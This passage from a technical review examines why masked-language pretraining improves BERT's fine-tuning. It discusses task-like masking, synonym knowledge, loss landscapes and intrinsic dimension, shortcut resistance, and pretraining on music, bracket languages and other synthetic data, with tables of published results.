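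They then ran a more realistic test with BERT itself. They lacked the resources to pretrain BERT again, so they continued the masked training of the public model on text from each of three tasks and then fine-tuned it. For each task, they needed a list of words to mask so that filling in the blanks would resemble the task.

| Dataset | What the model has to decide | Texts for extra pretraining | Labelled examples | Source of the key words |
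|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | whether a film review is positive | 67,000 | 20 | a list of sentiment words |
| Hyperpartisan | whether a news article is extremely partisan | 100,000 | 515 | a list of words linked to emotions |
| AGNews | which of four topics a news article covers | 113,000 | 20 | the 1,000 words most useful to a simple topic classifier |

Three versions of BERT received extra pretraining: one with only key words masked, one with random words masked, and one with random words masked but never key words. A fourth version received no extra pretraining. Masking only key words gave the highest accuracy. Both kinds of random masking also beat no extra pretraining, but ordinary random masking scored much closer to the version that excluded key words than to the version that masked only key words. Task-like blanks therefore help when they are deliberately selected, but ordinary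 random masking benefits little from the few it includes.

The experiment measures what extra training adds to a BERT that has already filled in blanks across 3.3 billion words, many of them presumably in sentences like *I ___ this film*, so it can't show how much that earlier training contributed. The word lists are also incomplete, so the version without key words may have had some practice anyway. All three tasks classify single texts by sentiment, slant or topic, but the largest pretraining gains are on MNLI and QNLI, where it is harder to say what a practice blank would look like.

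A related idea is that the gain comes from the huge amount of pretraining text. *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (2022) describes models pretrained only on the text of the task itself, which beat models with standard large-scale pretraining on 7 of 10 datasets. Models fine-tuned on a different dataset from the one used in pretraining still achieved more than half of the standard model's gain in 88% of cases, even though the datasets ranged from news to tweets. Practice for one task or facts from billions of words can't easily explain these results. General knowledge of the language could, but the results don't show whether the useful part is grammar or word meaning.

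### Words with similar meanings

According to the distributional hypothesis, which the linguist Zellig Harris put forward in 1954, words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. If $a$ and $b$ are synonyms and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the words around them, then

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid a)\approx p(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid b)$$

A model that learns to predict words from their contexts could learn which words are interchangeable, which would help in fine-tuning. Suppose a task has only four labelled examples, in which *It is delicious* and *It is tasty* are positive while *It is awful* and *It is bad* are negative. Each adjective occurs only once, so a model that knows nothing about these words can't find any rule. A model that knows *tasty* and *delicious* are alike has two examples of the same thing, and it can also classify a new sentence with *tasty* after seeing only *delicious*.

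Sinha and colleagues suggested the distributional hypothesis as one reason their shuffled models succeeded. *The Distributional Hypothesis Does Not Fully Explain the Benefits* (Chiang and Yogatama, 2023) tested one part of the hypothesis, knowledge of synonyms. Syntax alone can't supply this knowledge, since *tasty* and *awful* can occupy the same place in a dependency tree.

The experiment uses an invented language made of concepts, each with two interchangeable words, $a_i$ and $b_i$. To write a sentence, a program picks one of two Markov chains, which choose each concept at random with probabilities that depend on the previous concept. It then picks a word for each concept. In the first version of the language, it chooses between the two words at random, so both occur in the same contexts. In the second, it uses only $a$-words with the first chain and only $b$-words with the second, so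 nothing in the text shows that the two words mean the same thing.

Chiang and Yogatama pretrained one Transformer on each version with masked word prediction. The later task was to decide whether a sentence contains words from three chosen sets of concepts in a particular order. Which of the two words expresses a concept does not affect the answer.

They first fine-tuned both models on data in which half the sentences used $a$-words and the first chain, and the other half used $b$-words and the second chain. A model that knows the synonyms can learn one rule from all the examples, while a model that doesn't has to learn two rules, each from half the data. As expected, the model that had seen synonyms in the same contexts improved faster as the number of examples grew. So knowing synonyms lets a model learn from less data, although this advantage sometimes disappeared when words consisted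 of several tokens.

They then fine-tuned the models only on $a$-words from the first chain and tested them on other sentences. The model without knowledge of synonyms failed completely on $b$-words. The other model handled them at first, but its advantage shrank as the fine-tuning data increased, perhaps because the training overwrote what it had learned. Including 10% of sentences with $b$-words prevented this loss.

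When the test sentences used familiar $a$-words but combined them according to the second chain, both pretrained models did better than a model without pretraining, and knowing the synonyms made no difference. Masked pretraining must therefore teach something besides synonyms that helps with new combinations of familiar words. The experiment doesn't show what this is, but it could be information about order, because the pretraining text has sequential structure and the task depends on the order of the concepts.

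To test whether the same holds for real language, Chiang and Yogatama fine-tuned the smaller BERT on SST-2 and MNLI. They replaced parts of the test examples, from single words to whole sentences, with approximate paraphrases, using synonyms from a dictionary or translating longer passages into German and back. For each replacement, they measured how much the fine-tuned model's answer changed and how differently the pretrained BERT treated the two expressions. For the second measure, they compared the pretrained model's predictions for blanks, such as one after a noun. *Cat* and *dog* would both make *walk* likely, but only *dog* would make *bark* likely.

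If the fine-tuned model handled paraphrases well because it had learned about synonyms in pretraining, measures of its paraphrase performance and its synonym knowledge should rise and fall together. Their correlation stayed below 0.15 on both tasks throughout fine-tuning, so one measure accounted for at most about 2% of the variation in the other.

The low figure is weaker evidence against the distributional hypothesis than it seems. One blank per expression is a crude measure of what BERT knows about the expression's meaning, and random error in a measure lowers any correlation. Chiang and Yogatama also considered only synonyms, not other relations such as those between a dog and an animal or a cause and its effect. Their results show that knowledge of synonyms is useful but insufficient. They don't rule out a larger role for word meaning in general, which the shuffled models may have learned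 from co-occurrence.

### A better starting point for fine-tuning

Training a network is a search for weights that give a low loss, and the result can depend on where the search starts. On this view, pretraining helps mainly because it leaves the weights where fine-tuning can easily find a good solution.

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT*, mapped this region. They fine-tuned the larger BERT on MNLI, RTE, SST-2 and MRPC, and also trained the same network on each task from random weights. Then they computed the training loss at many points around the starting weights $\theta_0$:

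$$f(\alpha,\beta)=\mathcal{J}(\theta_0+\alpha\delta_1+\beta\delta_2)$$

Here $\mathcal{J}$ is the loss on the task, $\delta_1$ is the total change that training made to the weights, and $\delta_2$ is the change from training on a different dataset, rescaled to the same length. The point $f(0,0)$ is the start of training and $f(1,0)$ is the end.

The pretrained network's loss fell smoothly and ended in a wide basin, where small changes to the weights did little harm. The network that started with random weights followed a rougher path to a narrower basin, and on MRPC that path crossed a ridge of higher loss. Networks trained from random weights needed more training, usually ended with a higher loss, and did worse on new examples even where the training losses were comparable. Hao and colleagues also trained BERT on MRPC's 3,700 examples for 20 more passes after the usual five, and it still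 did about as well as before.

They also tested which of BERT's 24 layers fine-tuning needs to change. They reset one third of the fine-tuned network's layers to their pretrained values and measured its accuracy.

| Task | Nothing reset | Layers 0–7 reset | Layers 8–15 reset | Layers 16–23 reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.54 | 86.73 | 84.71 | 32.85 |
| RTE | 75.45 | 73.29 | 70.04 | 47.29 |
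| SST-2 | 94.04 | 93.69 | 93.12 | 59.29 |
| MRPC | 90.20 | 87.99 | 80.15 | 78.17 |

The lowest layers worked equally well for MNLI with or without fine-tuning, so what they learned in pretraining was already useful for the task. Tenney and colleagues had found more grammatical information in lower layers than in higher ones, so this result is compatible with the syntactic explanation. But the lowest layers also contain information about word meaning, and we can't tell from the table which kind of information helps.

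Fine-tuning can fail even from good pretrained weights. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) attributes failed runs on RTE, MRPC and CoLA to gradients that became too small for learning to proceed. These runs began from the same pretrained weights as successful ones but ended in a different valley with a higher training loss. Hao and colleagues' maps also show only two of some 345 million directions, one for each of the network's weights, so the wide basins may be narrow in the others.

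#### How many numbers fine-tuning needs

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured the quality of a starting point in a different way. Instead of changing all $D$ weights of a network freely, they changed only $d$ numbers:

$$\theta^D=\theta^D_0+P(\theta^d)$$

A fixed random transformation $P$ turns the $d$ numbers in $\theta^d$ into changes to all $D$ weights, so the search can move in only $d$ random directions. The intrinsic dimension $d_{90}$ is the smallest $d$ at which the model reaches 90% of its score with ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives the estimates from a version of the method that also adjusts how much each layer changes.

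| Model | $d_{90}$ on MRPC | $d_{90}$ on QQP |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| Larger BERT | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| Smaller RoBERTa | 896 | 896 |
| Larger RoBERTa | 207 | 774 |

The larger RoBERTa reached the MRPC target by tuning 207 numbers, although it has hundreds of millions of weights. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and estimated $d_{90}$ for six tasks every 10,000 updates. $d_{90}$ fell steadily during pretraining, although the model was not trained on the tasks.

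They connect this with how well a model does on new examples. For a network that someone trains in this restricted way on $m$ examples, they prove that with high probability

$$\mathcal{L}_0\le\hat{\mathcal{L}}_0+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the error rate on new examples and $\hat{\mathcal{L}}_0$ the error rate on the training examples. On MRPC, ignoring the constant that the $O$ hides, the last term is about 0.24 for the larger RoBERTa, with $d=207$. If $d$ were the smaller BERT's full 110 million weights, the term would be about 170, and the bound would say nothing, because an error rate can't exceed 1.

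The bound doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning, which changes every weight. A model can also reach the 90% target without the full gain from pretraining. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, the smaller RoBERTa scored 91.25 on QQP after pretraining, which puts the target at 82.1, only slightly above the 81.53 that the same network scored from random weights. On MRPC the target would be 80.2, about halfway between the scores with and without pretraining. A low $d_{90}$ therefore shows that a small change to the pretrained weights is enough for a fairly good score, but not that the same change would produce the whole gain.

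#### What makes it a good starting point

Aghajanyan and colleagues don't know why pretraining lowers the intrinsic dimension. One possible reason is that the pretrained weights already encode the distinctions a task needs, whether syntactic, semantic or both, so the model has little left to learn in fine-tuning. If so, the optimisation account describes the effect of this knowledge and is not a rival explanation. Measuring $d_{90}$ on models pretrained on shuffled text would show whether word order contributes to the lower dimension.

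The account would be a competing explanation if the benefit came from the weights' numerical properties, such as their typical size in each layer, regardless of what they encode. Chiang and Yogatama tested this by randomly rearranging the weights within each part of their pretrained network before fine-tuning, which removed whatever their arrangement encoded. The network then did only marginally better than one with random weights.

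Some of the gain, however, doesn't require any knowledge of sentences. Cheng-Han Chiang (2020) found in *Pre-Training a Language Model Without Human Language* that masked models pretrained on data without structure still beat models trained directly on GLUE tasks. Sinha and colleagues' frequency-only model, pretrained without real sentences, also beat a model started from random weights. Its lead was about 16% of the total pretraining gain on QNLI, 31% on MNLI and 42% on QQP, though the QNLI figure is very uncertain. If these shares are roughly right, neither syntax nor co-occurrence can explain this part of the gain, which may come from better-scaled weights or from learning word frequencies.

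### Resistance to misleading words

Neural networks tend to rely on the simplest pattern that fits their training data, even when a more complicated one would be more accurate. Researchers call this simplicity bias. For example, a hate speech detector may learn to associate words like *gay* or *woman* with hate speech, because they are common in hateful texts, and then flag harmless texts that contain them.

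Ting-Rui Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, argues that masked pretraining counteracts this. Let $X_1$ be the misleading word, $X_2$ the rest of the sentence and $Y$ the label. During pretraining, the model sometimes has to predict $X_1$ from $X_2$, so it learns the probabilities $\Pi=P(X_1\mid X_2)$, which say how much the context resembles one in which that word usually appears. Chiang proves that if these probabilities are exact and the context determines the label, then

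$$I(\Pi;Y)\ge I(X_1;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The prediction from the context is at least as informative about the label as the word itself. Chiang also proves that a simple method can learn from $\Pi$ at least as fast as from the word. After pretraining, a network therefore has an alternative that is about equally easy to learn and depends on the context.

In a toy problem, a two-layer network had to predict a label from a shortcut that was nearly always right and a reliable feature with 500 possible values. Without pretraining, it took 1,953 steps on average to stop making errors. After pretraining to predict the shortcut from the reliable feature, it took 857. Pretraining didn't speed up learning when the shortcut was wrong too often to be much use.

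Chiang then tested the idea on two real tasks. One was finding names of people, places and organisations in news text. Because a model may simply memorise the names in its training data, Chiang built a second test set with new names. The other task was hate speech detection, with a separate measure for harmless texts that mention groups such as women or gay people. Chiang kept BERT's word vectors but reset its other layers, and pretrained the network on each task's text under various masking rules. The table gives F1 scores for names, accuracy for hate speech, and the percentage of these harmless texts that the model wrongly flagged.

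| Pretraining | Names, original test | Names, new names | Hate speech, all texts | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 38.7 | 83.9 | 46.3 |
| Random words hidden | 74.2 | 56.5 | 83.1 | 25.1 |
| Same, but sparing some random words | 72.7 | 56.5 | 83.3 | 25.7 |
| Same, but sparing the misleading words | 72.9 | 53.2 | 84.1 | 32.5 |

The third row is the right comparison for the fourth, because both rules hide the same number of words on average. Never hiding the misleading words lowered the score on new names by 3.3 points and increased the share of wrongly flagged texts by 6.8. The syntactic explanation doesn't predict such a difference, since a few more or fewer blanks on identity words should hardly affect how much grammar a model learns.

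This mechanism explains only part of the benefit. Pretraining raised the score on new names by 17.8 points, and 14.5 points of that gain remained when the model never had to predict names. For the flagged texts, about two thirds of the improvement remained. Pretraining also didn't improve accuracy on hate speech as a whole. The simplicity-bias account is therefore most relevant when the test data differ from the training data, but the GLUE gains come mostly from test data that resemble the training data.

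Syntactic knowledge may even help this mechanism work. A model could use a blank's grammatical position, for example as the subject of *said*, to judge whether it should contain a name. But pretraining doesn't protect a model from every shortcut. In McCoy and colleagues' HANS test, BERT relied on words shared between two sentences, even where it had the grammatical knowledge to do better. Chiang's theory doesn't cover that shortcut, which depends on a relation between two whole sentences rather than on a single misleading word.

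### Structure without words

Another possible explanation is that pretraining teaches something more abstract than English syntax, such as how to link items that are far apart in a sequence. If so, pretraining on data with no English words should help.

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, pretrained LSTM networks to predict the next item in various kinds of sequence. They then froze each network and trained only new word vectors on Spanish, so the network could learn the vocabulary but nothing more about how words combine. The table shows perplexity on Spanish text, where lower is better.

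| Pretraining data | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words, all equally common | 513.66 |
| Random words, as common as in Spanish | 493.15 |
| Classical piano music | 256.15 |
| Nested pairs of symbols | 170.98 |
| Java code without comments | 139.10 |

Pretraining on music halved the perplexity on Spanish, though music shares no vocabulary with Spanish and the music data used only 310 different symbols. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky used nested pairs to find out what kind of structure helps. Each symbol in that data occurs twice, like an opening and a closing bracket, and the pairs never cross. They expected the nesting to matter, since phrases within phrases are central to grammar, but data in which pairs could cross gave the same result. However, the crossing pairs still contained some linguistic information, because the distances between their symbols came from the distances between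 linked words in Spanish dependency trees.

Ri and Tsuruoka (2022), in *Pretraining with Artificial Language*, suspected that the problem with the earlier data was that each linked pair consisted of the same symbol twice, whereas linked words in English are usually different, as in *I am*. They compared pairs of identical symbols with pairs of different ones, such as `(5` and `5)`. A nested sequence might be `(5 (84 84) 5)`, and a crossing one `(5 (84 5) 84)`. They pretrained three-layer LSTMs and Transformers, froze them, and measured their perplexity on English newspaper text.

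| Pretraining data | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Identical symbols, pairs may cross | 232.9 | 191.9 |
| Identical symbols, nested | 203.8 | 212.4 |
| Different symbols, pairs may cross | 187.2 | 175.7 |
| Different symbols, nested | 175.7 | 160.6 |

With different symbols, nesting helped both networks, and the difference was statistically significant for the Transformer. Pretraining on real languages worked better, and English, Spanish and Japanese worked about equally well as preparation for English.

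Ri and Tsuruoka also pretrained small Transformers with masking, which is closer to BERT, and tested them on dependency parsing. Nested pairs again worked better than crossing ones, and both beat a frozen network with random weights. An artificial language with no structure beyond words sharing a topic helped with next-word prediction but not with parsing. So co-occurrence alone was poor preparation for a syntactic task, which agrees with the low scores of Sinha's shuffled models on grammatical agreement. Most GLUE tasks depend on syntax much less directly than parsing does.

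When they probed the networks, they found that masked training on nested data had taught the networks to store information about a word's nearest neighbours on either side in that word's vector. They concluded that part of what carries over between languages is the knowledge that a word depends on its neighbours at particular positions. This knowledge is less than a grammar, but it would help a model learn one.

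Cheng-Han Chiang found that pretraining a masked model on one simple hierarchical dataset prepared it for GLUE about as well as pretraining on a human language other than English, though other structured data worked less well. *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) extends this approach by pretraining RoBERTa models on several artificial datasets of about 100 million tokens each. It excludes the GLUE tasks RTE and CoLA because their scores vary too much between runs. Ri and Tsuruoka describe its models as doing reasonably well on GLUE after pretraining on data with links between tokens.

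### Synthetic warm-up at larger scale

Researchers have recently turned these experiments into a practical method called pre-pretraining, in which they briefly train a model on synthetic sequences before pretraining it on ordinary text. Earlier studies attributed the benefit to a grammatical prior, meaning that the model learns about structure from the synthetic data and applies it to natural grammar. *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) offers a similar interpretation for music, attributing the benefit to attention weights that track long-range links and hierarchical patterns.

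Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested this interpretation in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, using next-word models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model trained on synthetic data for 500 steps, then on 21 billion tokens of real text, or up to 100 billion in longer runs. The main synthetic task used several types of brackets whose pairs may cross, as in ( [ ( ] ) ).

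Models with and without the warm-up were compared at three sizes and on four mixtures of training text. The warm-up raised the average score on ten reading, science and common-sense benchmarks by at least 0.6 points in 9 of the 12 comparisons, and the average gain in those nine was 1.6 points. Warming up on ordinary text changed the average score by between −0.2 and 0.4 points, depending on model size, so the extra training steps weren't responsible for the gains. In a longer run, a warmed-up model with three billion parameters scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while a model of the same size without a warm-up scored 62.0 after 84 billion.

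If the benefit came from a grammatical prior, the warm-up should also improve BLiMP scores. Yamaguchi and colleagues called a gain stable if its average over the second half of training was larger than its variation between checkpoints. The BLiMP gain was stable in only one of the 12 comparisons. In a second test, a model has to repeat a list of nouns from earlier in a text. The warm-up improved results on this test in all 12 comparisons, and the gain was stable in seven.

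They also tried other synthetic tasks with three-billion-parameter models. One adds markers that show which brackets match. Another shows successive states of a neural cellular automaton, a grid in which a fixed rule updates each cell from its neighbours. Its patterns repeat over time but don't nest, and no formal grammar generates them. The last is to remove duplicates from a list while keeping the order. The table shows the change relative to a model without a warm-up, averaged over the four text mixtures. For the noun lists, a lower loss is better.

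| Warm-up task | Ten benchmarks | BLiMP | Loss on noun lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (actual scores) | 49.4 | 79.0 | 3.308 |
| Brackets that may cross | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| Brackets with markers | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| Cellular automaton | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| Removing duplicates | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

The cellular automaton worked as well as the bracket languages, so a warm-up doesn't need a grammar to be useful. Yamaguchi and colleagues think the three helpful tasks teach a model to find a specific earlier item in a sequence, such as the opening bracket that matches a closing one. In the harmful task, removing duplicates, a model only needs to know whether an item has occurred before, not where. This explanation fits the results, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and a single harmful task is a weak test of it.

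The evidence against a grammatical prior also has a weakness, because BLiMP scores fluctuated a great deal during training. In one long run, the warmed-up model scored 3.1 points above its counterpart at 42 billion tokens and 15.5 points below it at 100 billion. A modest improvement in grammar would be hard to detect against such noise, especially since most configurations had only one run. The automaton's success is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on whether BLiMP gains are stable.

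The ability to find earlier items may also overlap with the ability to track syntax. To choose *are* in the keys sentence, a next-word model has to find *keys* and ignore *cabinet*. Practice at finding earlier items could help it do this without teaching it which noun is the subject.

All these models train on billions of tokens of real text after the warm-up, so their gains of one or two points measure what synthetic structure adds to ordinary pretraining. BERT's much larger gains measure the effect of pretraining on text itself. BERT is also trained to fill in masked words, so it can use the words on both sides of a blank and has less need to search a long stretch of earlier text.
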